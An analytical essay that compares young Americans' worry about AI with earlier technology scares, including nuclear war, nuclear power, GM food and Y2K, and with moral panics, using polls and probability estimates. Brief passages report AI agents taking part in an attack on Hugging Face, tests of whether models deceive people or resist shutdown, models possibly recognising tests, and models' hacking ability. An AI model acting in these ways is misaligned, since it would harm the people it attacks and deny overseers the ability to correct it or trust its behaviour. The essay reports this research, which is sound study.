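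The barrier never appeared. In a January 2024 YouGov poll, 71% of Americans aged 30 and over said someone in their household owned a computer in 1999. Legislators regulated particular uses of computers rather than computers in general. For example, the US Privacy Act of 1974 limited what federal agencies could do with their records on individuals.

Computers eliminated many jobs for typists and switchboard operators, but the share of Americans aged 16 and over who had a job rose from 55% in 1963 to 64% in 1999, largely because more women went out to work. The fear of mass unemployment was wrong for at least those 36 years, although the 92% who thought nobody could escape computers were right.

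### High-school seniors and nuclear war

The closest precedent for a generation worried about a technology comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan project that has surveyed high school seniors since 1975. It selects about 130 schools at random, and in its first years roughly four in five of the selected students took part. One question lists national problems, including the "chance of nuclear war", and asks how often the students worry about each. Every class answers at about the same age, so a trend in the answers can't come from respondents growing older.

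The share of boys who worried "often" about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982, and the share who never worried fell from 20% to 5%, according to *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986). Girls' answers changed similarly. Concern about AI among under-30s has also risen 24 points since 2021, though worrying "often" is a stronger answer than being more concerned than excited.

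The share of students who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would "probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime also rose, from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. Among boys, frequent worry grew about twice as much as this expectation.

#### Open and closed questions

Other surveys differed widely on how much young people worried. When researchers asked 356 students around Chicago about problems facing the world, only about a fifth brought up nuclear war or nuclear energy. In California, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 students a list of 20 possible worries, and 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war.

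*The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined this kind of discrepancy. Answers to an open question, which people give in their own words, depend on salience, meaning what comes to mind without a prompt. A closed question names nuclear war and asks respondents to judge it. Someone who hasn't thought about nuclear war for weeks may still find it very worrying when it appears on a list.

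Open questions, which offer no list of answers, can also produce high figures. In a Finnish survey of 6,851 young people, 81% named war among their three main fears, and in Toronto 51% of students named war and peace among their three greatest worries. Asking about fears probably brings war to mind more readily than asking about problems. On the Californian list, students ranked nuclear war behind the death of a parent and getting bad grades, which can't be seen from a single percentage.

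#### Were the children harmed, or repeating their parents?

Beardslee, a psychiatrist, had run one of the first such studies with John Mack, who later introduced the alien abduction survey to clinicians. They questioned 1,143 students between 1978 and 1980 and found many of them pessimistic and alone with their fears. Beardslee admits that the questionnaire covered only nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in. He was still disturbed that the threat might be affecting children's development, and he wanted schools and parents to discuss it with them.

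Robert Coles, another psychiatrist, drew the opposite conclusion from his own interviews. He thought that the deeply worried children mostly had upper-class parents in the antinuclear movement, and that some children might be pretending. Coles didn't report how many children he had interviewed or how he had chosen them.

The larger surveys don't fit Coles's account well. In 1982, seniors who weren't planning to go to college gave more pessimistic answers than those who were, and 46% of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34% of white seniors. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, found similar answers across economic backgrounds.

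Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, summarises a 1986 analysis in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished worrying about annihilation from expecting it. They called frequent worry "nuclear concern". "Nuclear despair" was the belief that annihilation is likely and that humanity probably won't survive. The two were barely correlated. Concerned students tended to be interested in government and inclined to take part in politics. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that despairing students tended to have low self-esteem and poor mental health.

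So some of the evidence against Coles, such as the gap between black and white seniors, measures despair and doesn't help much in identifying who was concerned. The Chicago study is a better test because it recorded who brought up nuclear issues on their own. The fifth of participants who did so didn't differ from the rest in class, race or sex.

The distinction also complicates the claim that the threat was harming children. Despair may have damaged some students' mental health, but an unhappy teenager may also expect the worst about everything, including the bomb. In California, the most worried students had better scores for self-esteem and adjustment than the others. In Toronto, however, 16% of students said they had sought advice or counselling at school about nuclear war. That is twice the share who felt afraid almost every day, so many of those conversations may have been ordinary.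 Beardslee writes that no study had shown that the threat caused serious psychological illness, and that no large study had tried to, so the question was still open in 1986.

Adults argued over what the young should see. In November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Conservatives called it propaganda, and commentators on the left and right feared that it would spread despair. But Powell finds that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, before the film aired, so it can't have caused the rise. In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman conclude that young people tended to decide that war wasn't imminent rather than become fatalistic. World events probably explain the rise better than films or activist parents. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and both sides were preparing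 or installing new missiles in Europe, which gave children and adults the same reasons to worry.

#### How the worry faded

Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, a US government table, continues the series. Between about 2,500 and 3,400 seniors answered each year, which is enough to make most of these changes much larger than chance:

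| Worry "often" or "sometimes" (%) | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war | 69 | 69 | 57 | 45 | 33 | 28 | 22 |
| Pollution | 49 | 44 | 46 | 67 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Race relations | 43 | 43 | 53 | 57 | 69 | 72 | 71 |
| Crime and violence | 84 | 79 | 84 | 89 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Economic problems | 66 | 61 | 56 | 57 | 71 | 63 | 58 |

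Worry about nuclear war fell by 48 points in 12 years. More than a third of that fall had happened by spring 1989, before the Berlin Wall opened. The largest one-year drop, 11 points, came between the spring surveys of 1986 and 1987, when the American and Soviet leaders were negotiating but hadn't yet signed the treaty that removed their medium-range missiles. Young people seem to have responded to better relations between the two countries, since tens of thousands of warheads still existed in 1996.

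The seniors did worry more about race relations, pollution and crime than their predecessors had. In a 2020 survey of millennials for the Red Cross, nuclear war ranked low among the issues affecting people around the world, according to CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal*. Four years later, 32% of American adults thought a nuclear war was likely within three years, according to Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans*. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend, but the second result suggests that a fear can return when the news gets worse.

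No nuclear war has happened, but that is weaker evidence against the worried students than it seems. If the risk had been 1% a year since 1984, the chance of avoiding one for the next 42 years would have been 0.99⁴², or 66%. At 2% a year, it would have been 43%. Either risk would justify a lot of worry, and neither would make the absence of a nuclear war so far surprising. The seniors who expected annihilation in their lifetime haven't been proven wrong yet, because the class of 1982 is only in its early sixties.

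### Nuclear power

From 1974, pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured "building more nuclear power plants", as one of several proposals for dealing with the energy crisis. Rosa tracked the answers in a 1994 study with Riley Dunlap and again in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001). A large majority were in favour before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. People were ambivalent afterwards, and a large majority were opposed after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. In March 1999, 60% still opposed new plants and 26% favoured them.

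Analysts read the early results differently. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, concluded that support "did not erode" after the accident. Most people had already considered a reactor accident likely and still thought that safety problems could be solved. Resources, the magazine that published the review, noted that support in the Harris poll had already slipped from 3-to-1 to 2-to-1 by October 1978. With two more decades of data, Rosa judged that the accident had dampened enthusiasm significantly.

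Rosa wasn't consistent about the causes, however. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports his view that much of the turn against nuclear power in the early 1980s accompanied the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. But in the 2001 article, he wrote that Chernobyl had "crystallized" the opposition. If the weapons mattered, the students' worry about war and adults' rejection of power plants may have had partly the same cause.

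The wording of the question matters here too. In a 1999 Associated Press poll, 45% supported using nuclear energy to produce electricity, down from 55% in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Far fewer, 26%, wanted new plants, because people could accept existing reactors without wanting more. Half of respondents thought a serious accident was likely at an American plant, the same share as ten years earlier, although 60% thought the plants had become safer.

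Opinion has since recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% favoured nuclear energy in March 2025 and 35% opposed it. A nearby plant is less popular, but Gallup (2026) found that 45% would favour one in their area, up from 34% in 2001, while 53% were opposed. Adults aged 18 to 34 were almost evenly split on a local plant (50% to 47%), whereas people aged 55 and over opposed one by 59% to 39%. Everyone in the younger group was born after Chernobyl. The age gap could be a cohort effect, in which people who remember the accidents keep their doubts, but a single survey can't rule out that people become more opposed as they age.

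Orders for new reactors in the United States stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, while supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Rosa notes that as of 2001 nobody had ordered a reactor since 1978. These dates don't fit well with the common view that public fear ended reactor building. Existing reactors continued to supply about a fifth of the country's electricity and became much more reliable. According to the American Nuclear Society, the profession's own association, a typical plant produced a little over 60% of its maximum output before 1979 and about 90% in the 2000s.

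The reactor accidents that people feared did happen. The one at Three Mile Island, in the United States, killed nobody, as Gallup points out. The one at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and caused thousands of cases of thyroid cancer, mostly in people who had been children at the time.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Eurobarometer, the European Union's survey programme, has asked about biotechnology since 1991. In early 2010, interviewers in every member state asked people whether they agreed that the development of genetically modified food should be encouraged. Across the EU, 23% agreed and 61% disagreed. A tendency to agree with any statement would have raised the share who agreed, so it can't explain the opposition.

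Many scientists and companies blamed fear of genetically modified food on ignorance. Surveys gave some support to this view, since fewer than half of Europeans correctly rejected the claim that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. Critics of the technology answered that people could reasonably object to who controlled it, or to a product that offered shoppers little benefit.

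Governments responded more strongly than in the other cases. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, then required labels on food that contained them, and since 2015 has let member states ban farmers from growing even approved crops. European farmers have grown only one modified crop on any scale, a type of maize, mainly in Spain. But European livestock still eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

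By 2019, 27% of Europeans picked genetically modified ingredients as one of their main concerns about food, fewer than picked pesticides or antibiotics. People chose from a list, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier one. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Here the restrictions can't explain the lack of harm, because Americans had been eating these foods for 20 years without such restrictions.

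### The year-2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Between December 1998 and December 1999, Gallup asked random samples of American adults five times whether this would cause major problems, minor problems or none. About 1,000 people took part in the last survey:

| % of adults | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
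|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about the fault | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Had stockpiled or would stockpile food and water | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |

People became less worried as they heard more about the fault, but more of them planned to stockpile. The two trends are compatible because even someone who thinks trouble is unlikely may buy a few cans of food, which cost little.

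The public looked more worried two weeks later because the question had changed. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that on 28 December, 37% thought major problems in the United States were very or somewhat likely. The earlier question let people answer "minor problems", and 70% did. In the 28 December poll, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction.

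When the date changed to 2000, little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and degraded service from a spy satellite among hundreds of mostly minor failures. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on preparation. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion.

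The committee thought the Y2K money was well spent, because the threat had looked real in 1998 and early 1999 and doing nothing seemed too dangerous. Quiggin (2005), an economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of it was wasted. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Many small businesses and schools also did little and then fixed whatever broke. Quiggin adds that organisations had begun to use the year 2000 in their accounts during 1999 without any reported failure of a critical system. He thinks managers still had good reason to overspend, because they would be blamed for a failure but could present a quiet New Year as proof that the repairs had worked.

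The committee had already answered part of this. It was surprised by how little went wrong abroad, and suggested that countries that started late had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using what others had learned. Some had set their clocks back. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't copy Italy if borrowing other people's solutions worked so well, but at least one country had to find those solutions first.

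The committee's own evidence supports the sceptics on one important point. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into lifts, vehicles and machinery to fail. Tests a year later put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The most frightening predictions had centred on these chips, because nobody could have replaced them all in time.

Public memory of the Y2K bug changed more than the evidence did. CBS News' *Poll* (2000) found that on 2 January 2000, 63% of Americans credited the time and effort spent on repairs for the lack of problems, while 32% said the problems had never been serious. When YouGov asked people aged 30 and over in 2024, 14% chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed" and 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources". The second poll used an opt-in sample and different wording, but such a large reversal probably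 reflects a real change of mind. Memory of stockpiling faded too. In December 1999, 42% told Gallup they had stockpiled food and water or would do so, and in January about a quarter told CBS News they had. In 2024, 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies.

### Do technology panics follow a cycle?

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) proposes that worries about new technologies recur in a four-stage cycle. People first become alarmed about a technology, often because it takes up children's time and coincides with social changes they already dislike. Politicians take up these concerns and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists lack a general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again from basic questions. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology is causing alarm.

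Orben, a psychologist, draws her examples mostly from children's leisure. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Few parents today would worry about a child who listened to radio plays. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, which helped bring in restrictions on them. Concern then moved to television.

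The research on children and nuclear war matches her third stage well. Beardslee found that nearly all of it dated from the early 1960s or from after 1980, and he saw no similar field to use as a model. The rest of the cycle fits less well. Children weren't using nuclear weapons, and the seniors' worry declined as relations between the superpowers improved. Other worries grew, but most of them were unrelated to new technology.

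Early fears about computers loosely fit the cycle, because computers became familiar before anyone had settled how they affected people. Nuclear power and genetically modified food contradict the fourth stage. Opposition to nuclear power lasted through the arrival of video games, the internet and smartphones, and European governments restricted genetically modified crops without waiting for scientists to agree. The year-2000 bug hardly fits the cycle, because it came from old software rather than a new technology, engineers could look for it in the code, and everyone knew when the predictions would be tested.

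The cycle therefore describes research on children and media better than fear of technology in general. It is also based on worries that look amusing now. Leaded petrol would be a very different example, because doctors warned about it in the 1920s and it harmed children for decades afterwards.

The precautionary principle requires a technology's makers to show that it is harmless. Orben called this an "extreme" solution that tends to overlook benefits, but she has since become more willing to act on incomplete evidence. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias propose in a later paper that protective measures be tested while researchers are still gathering evidence of harm. They also accuse technology companies of using the slow pace of science to resist regulation.

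### Harm that may have been prevented

| Case | Did the worry last? | Did policy change? | Did the harm come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Unclear, because questions changed | Rules on records and privacy | Some occupations shrank, but no mass unemployment by 1999 |
| Nuclear war (high-school seniors) | No, it fell from 69% in 1986 to 20% in 1995 | Arms treaties from 1987, with no proven link to young people's worry | No nuclear war so far |
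| Nuclear power (US) | Yes, for decades, before support recovered | Stricter safety rules, but reactor orders had already stopped | No deaths at Three Mile Island, a deadly accident at Chernobyl |
| Modified food (EU) | Yes, for at least a decade | Yes, more than in any other case | No good evidence of harm to health |
| Year-2000 fault (US) | No, it fell before the date arrived | Large repair programme | Minor failures |

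The last column can't simply be used to mark the worried right or wrong, because worry can lead to precautions that prevent the harm. Suppose that in 1999 someone thought it as likely as not that the year-2000 fault was serious. If it was serious, they gave the American repairs a 95% chance of success, and if it wasn't, nothing would go wrong anyway. After a quiet New Year in the United States, the probability that the fault had been serious would be

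0.95 / (0.95 + 1) = 49%

so the quiet New Year should hardly have changed their mind. The jump to 68% who now call the problem exaggerated needs some other justification.

Places that took fewer precautions provide better evidence of how serious the fault was. If a serious fault would have left Italy only a 20% chance of escaping trouble, Italy's quiet New Year lowers the probability that the fault was serious from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 17%. If late repairs and borrowed solutions had given Italy a 70% chance, the probability falls only to 41%. The dispute between Quiggin and the Senate committee is largely about which figure is closer to the truth. Quiggin notes in a later essay, *Y2K*, that almost no peer-reviewed research ever evaluated how serious the problem was.

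Even where precautions worked, the public worry measured in polls may not have prompted them. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate American repairs of the Year 2000 computer bug in February 1998. Ten months later, only 39% of adults had heard a great deal about the bug. Officials and engineers were evidently acting on their own fears, or their lawyers' fears, before most of the public paid much attention.

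Lists of failed predictions often don't account for prevention. Palladium's magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* includes toxic pollution among the disasters that never happened, but it also explains that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s, which is a good explanation for why the air and rivers improved.

Nuclear testing is a similar case. In the 1950s and early 1960s, people feared radioactive fallout from bombs tested in the open air, and the fallout was measurable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty in 1963 to stop such tests, and fallout declined. Boyer (1984) writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that people welcomed the treaty as the start of a process that would end the nuclear menace. The treaty did not lead to that, but it removed most of the harm they had complained about.

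Precautions can also cause harm. Where utilities burned coal instead of building nuclear reactors, more people breathed polluted air. To the extent that public fear influenced those decisions, it helped avoid a small risk of a dramatic accident but contributed to a steady number of pollution deaths that hardly anyone noticed.

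## Is worry about AI another panic?

Some newspaper alarm about AI resembles earlier panics, but young people's worry, as polls measure it, does not closely resemble the satanic scare. Much of it concerns jobs, which statisticians can count, and those who worry do not want to punish an outcast group. It is hardest to judge whether the worry is out of proportion to the danger. Evidence on job losses is starting to come in, but anyone who calls worry about human extinction excessive is assuming that the danger is small.

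### The case for calling it a panic

In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times ran a column by Anita Chabria whose headline said the latest news about AI "should terrify all of us". flyingpenguin's *LA Times Reports AI as Today’s Satanic Panic*, a blog post from the same month, compares the column to press coverage of claims of satanic abuse in the 1980s. Chabria's experts included a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Roman Yampolskiy, an academic who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 99%. The blogger argues that all three belong to one small circle of people who warn about AI, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In the 1980s, therapists, prosecutors and reporters repeated one another's claims until nobody could tell where they had started.

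If the blogger is right about the circle, agreement among experts should count for much less. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an expert is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If three experts reached the claim independently, the reader's estimate should rise to 88%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, it should rise to 31%.

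According to the post, Chabria also made mistakes. She merged two separate reports about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). She cited an open letter as support for a pause, but its signatories had asked the government only for the means to coordinate a slowdown later.

But the blogger's corrections weaken the comparison with satanic cults. They refer to a report by two research groups, METR and Redwood, on about 1,200 AI agents that exchanged 70,000 messages. Some of the messages were sent during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators used one of OpenAI's models and $400,000 of credit from the company, so readers may question their independence. Even so, the case has a named victim and a record of what the agents did. The FBI's Kenneth Lanning found nothing comparable in more than 300 cases of alleged satanic abuse.

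Other writers focus on who benefits from the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe an inverted moral panic. Respectable authorities normally condemn a marginal group, but here the heads and chief scientists of AI companies warn the public about their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix think the warnings advertise the software, since anything that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and distract people from the industry's use of energy, water and other people's data. Writing from the political right, Hammer (2026) makes a similar point about industry leaders in *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate.

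Feeding alarm about one's own product is less new than Luccioni and LaCroix suggest. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, describes record producers who tried hard to provoke a panic about ecstasy at raves because the panic gave them free publicity. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't show that a claim is false. AI companies have reasons to play dangers down too, since frightened people may stop buying their products or vote for stricter rules.

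Luccioni and LaCroix call the underlying anxieties about AI "genuine and justified", and report that American employers cited AI when cutting more than 100,000 jobs in 2026. They mostly reserve the charge of panic for talk of extinction and the habit of treating "AI" as a single creature. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* blames the news media for much of the fear, but also acknowledges that algorithmic systems can pose real threats.

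Jonah Goldberg's column in The Fulcrum, *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers*, compares opposition to data centres with the 1980s alarm about the game Dungeons & Dragons. He gives some striking examples, including a commentator who likened data centres to the "neurons of the Antichrist". He also concedes that data centres use a lot of water and can push up electricity bills. Goldberg adds that people in a panic can't recognise it until it is over. If so, denying that you are panicking could never be evidence that you aren't. Similarly, a lack of bodies could never be evidence against the theory that satanists ate their victims.

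One recent study discusses both the satanic panic and the present, but it offers little support for comparing the panic with worry about AI. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, trace research on misinformation partly to psychologists who studied false memories during the satanic panic. They list five parallels between that period and 2026, none of which is about fear of AI. The parallels include new mass media and a widespread fear that powerful people are murdering children. Their modern example is QAnon, whose followers believe that a cabal of paedophiles runs the world.

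### Six criteria

Klofstad and colleagues give six criteria for a moral panic, drawing on the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, among others:

| Criterion | Does young Americans' worry about AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A sudden eruption of concern about new kinds of "deviants" | Partly |
| Hostility towards those people | Weakly |
| Measurable public concern | Yes |
| Agreement among large parts of the population that the threat is serious | Mostly |
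| Ambiguous tests for confirming the threat | Not for jobs, but largely for extinction |
| A response out of proportion to the evidence | Depends on the danger, and nobody can yet tell for the largest |

Klofstad and colleagues warn that the criteria for a panic are vague. Nobody has said how fast a rise must be to count as sudden. AI, unlike the satanic panic, has earlier polls, which show concern among under-30s growing in two bursts. Gallup found that American adults' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

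Goode and Ben-Yehuda also expect panics to fade as quickly as they begin. Critcher (2008) writes in *Moral Panic Analysis* that the first British panic about "mugging", in the early 1970s, lasted 13 months. Young Americans' concern about AI has been rising for longer than that, so it looks less like a typical panic, though it could still turn out to be a slow one.

Of the criteria for a moral panic, hostility fits worry about AI worst. The satanic panic sent day-care workers to prison. Anger about AI has grown among the young, but its most likely targets are some of the richest companies in the world. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised a research institute in Montreal, but there is no evidence that most worried young people approve of such acts. Garland suggests that when the accused can defend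 themselves in public, the dispute becomes more like a "culture war" between rival groups. Critcher describes another possibility, proposed by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar in 2001, that moral panics were giving way to worries that start among ordinary people, about global risks with no clear culprit or solution.

Klofstad and colleagues treated the 29% of Americans who called some teachers and parents "groomers" as evidence of public concern in 2022. Concern about AI easily meets that standard, since 55% of young adults are more concerned than excited about it, but a justified worry would meet it too.

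Concern about AI is also broadly shared across groups. The Washington Stand reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies decision-making, found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that its full statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. However, people who agree that AI is worrying could still disagree about what the threat is.

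Some worries about AI are easier to test than others. Payroll records will show whether companies employ fewer young people in the jobs that AI can do. To study whether AI could turn against people, researchers put models in invented situations and see whether they deceive anyone or resist being switched off. The flyingpenguin blogger objects that such a scenario supplies the threat and the model merely responds to it. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the test. But researchers can change the scenario and run it again, which nobody could do to check a supposed memory of childhood in the 1950s.

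### Out of proportion to what?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda consider disproportion the core of the concept of moral panic. In a passage that Critcher quotes, they define it as concern beyond what would be "directly proportional to objective harm". Applying this definition requires estimating the harm independently of the people who are worried.

Some critics think sociologists who call a reaction excessive are only comparing it with their own picture of the problem. Garland discusses the writer Simon Watney's version of this argument and disagrees where the question is factual, since researchers can count robberies or measure damage. He accepts that it is harder to agree on the size of a potential threat, and harder still on how morally serious something is.

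Researchers can at least check specific claims. American campaigners in the early 1980s said that 1.5 million children went missing every year, and from 1985 journalists discredited the exaggerated claims. Goode later defended the concept of moral panic with the example of LSD, where he found sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. Checking can also show that a worry is justified. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various menaces were overblown, set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet but, according to Garland, concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

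The method gives a mixed result for jobs. Axios writes that, according to research, job losses from AI are far rarer than people think, and it blames alarming headlines. If young people overestimate how many jobs AI has already eliminated, they are exaggerating its effect so far. But 73% of them expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and counting today's losses can't show whether they are wrong.

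Klofstad and colleagues also define disproportion in terms of the actions people take, and telling a pollster that you are more concerned than excited is hardly an action. Most young adults go on using chatbots. Bans on building data centres are a better test of whether the worry is disproportionate. Luccioni and LaCroix mention temporary halts in New York State and Thailand, among other places. One could compare the losses from each halt with the water and electricity it saves local people and the noise it spares them, and the result would probably differ from place to place.

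With extinction, estimates of the danger vary so much that the same reaction could be absurdly strong or far too weak. Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and the population is about 340 million. AI would cause as many expected deaths over ten years if the chance that it killed everyone in that decade were

40,000 × 10 / 340,000,000 = 0.12%

or about 1 in 850. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10%, more than 80 times as high. Someone who thinks it is one in a million should worry far more about traffic. There is no agreed way to measure this probability, so the charge of panic depends on a number that its authors seldom give.

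Ball says the real dispute is about how the industry frames the question, not about probabilities. It's reasonable to ask why AI companies get to define what everyone discusses, but the answer wouldn't show how dangerous their products are. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) calls fears of extinction "clearly exaggerated" without estimating the risk. It also distinguishes panic from legitimate concern by whether people propose a remedy, which has nothing to do with the size of the harm. It lists racial errors in facial recognition under "moral panic" when people only state the problem, and bias in algorithms under real challenges when they also offer a solution.

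The Dutch historian Bregman argues the opposite in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He writes that one group of experts has made alarming predictions about AI for ten years and been right, while those who dismissed it as hype were repeatedly wrong. This is a good reason not to assume the danger is tiny. But being right about how capable AI will become doesn't mean someone is right about whether it will cause a catastrophe, and a forecast of extinction has no track record to check.

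### AI in a list with asteroids and aliens

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine things that might end the human race. The poll is now history, since AI and opinions about it have changed a great deal, but it offers a rare comparison of AI with other threats:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned (%) | Were under-30s more concerned than people aged 65 and over? |
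|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | No |
| World war | 66 | No |
| Pandemic | 53 | Not reported |
| Climate change | 52 | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| AI | 46 | Yes, by 30 points (60% and 30%) |
| Act of God | 42 | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Asteroid impact | 37 | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Global inability to have children | 31 | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Alien invasion | 25 | Yes, by about as much as for AI |

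Young adults had no special reason to fear an alien invasion in 2023. Before YouGov named any cause, 62% of under-30s and 29% of people aged 65 and over said they were concerned about human extinction. That 33-point gap was slightly larger than the gap for AI. Young adults' greater alarm about AI was therefore probably partly due to a general readiness to worry about the end of the world, or to say so in a survey.

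False answers may have widened the age gap, because this was an opt-in poll. About 100 people, or one respondent in ten, said they were concerned about all nine threats. Suppose about 40 of them were bogus respondents who claimed to be under 30, making up a fifth of that age group. The share of genuine young respondents concerned about AI would then be (60 − 20) / 80, or 50%, and the age gap would shrink from 30 points to 20.

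The poll is much weaker evidence about the recent rise in worry. In August 2023, four months after it, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 19 points lower than the share of the oldest adults, so fear of extinction evidently didn't determine their answers. A general readiness to worry could explain the rise since 2024 only if that readiness had also grown a lot since then.

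Naming a specific threat seems to have raised concern here too, because only 43% were concerned about extinction from any cause, fewer than were concerned about extinction from AI alone. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it. The effect was larger for nuclear weapons than for AI, so it isn't a sign of hysteria about AI in particular.

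### A technology that people use and others can test

The simplest objection to comparing worry about AI with the satanic panic is that AI exists and young people use it. In YouGov's poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't just more anxious about everything. But the frequent users were probably younger, which may account for some of the difference.

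According to an essay republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, fear of a new tool subsides once people become familiar with it and see that alarmists exaggerated. Among young Americans, though, chatbot use and concern about AI have both risen since 2024. Familiarity could still calm them, since daily users are less anxious than others.

Most of young people's fears about AI could also come true without any hidden evildoers. TechSpot reports that in 2025, 61% of young adults told Pew that AI could harm people's ability to think creatively, and 43% expected it to make people worse at solving problems. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* names job replacement as the main fear. Believers in a secret cult have to explain why nobody can find it, but employment figures will confirm or contradict a prediction of fewer jobs.

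Government bodies also measure some of the hazards directly. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can break into computer systems. In December 2025 it reported that models completed about half of the hacking tasks suited to a beginner, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Other researchers can repeat the test, and it is clear whether a model got into the system. This matters because the institute's staff may worry about AI, and a safety institute has some interest in finding risks. The result doesn't show how much damage criminals will do with such a model.

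### The public and the experts

If worry about AI were a panic, the people who know the technology best might be expected not to share it. Pew compared the two groups in a report published in April 2025. In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults, and between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences:

| % of each group | Public | AI experts |
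|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Fear that regulation won't go far enough | 58 | 56 |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public overall, but they were just as worried about inaccurate information and weak regulation. Calling the public's worry about those two subjects a panic would therefore mean calling the experts' worry a panic too.

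The 25-point gap on jobs could mean that the public exaggerated the danger or that the experts underestimated it. People who build AI systems know what AI can do, but not necessarily how employers will respond, and researchers whose careers depend on AI have reasons to think well of it. Even so, nearly two in five of the experts expected fewer jobs. Under-30s have since moved further from that figure, though the experts may have changed their minds too.

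The satanic panic is a warning against relying on experts alone, because many of the therapists who treated alleged victims believed the cults existed. The warning applies equally to AI experts who predict prosperity and those who predict extinction.

### What the choice of precedent assumes

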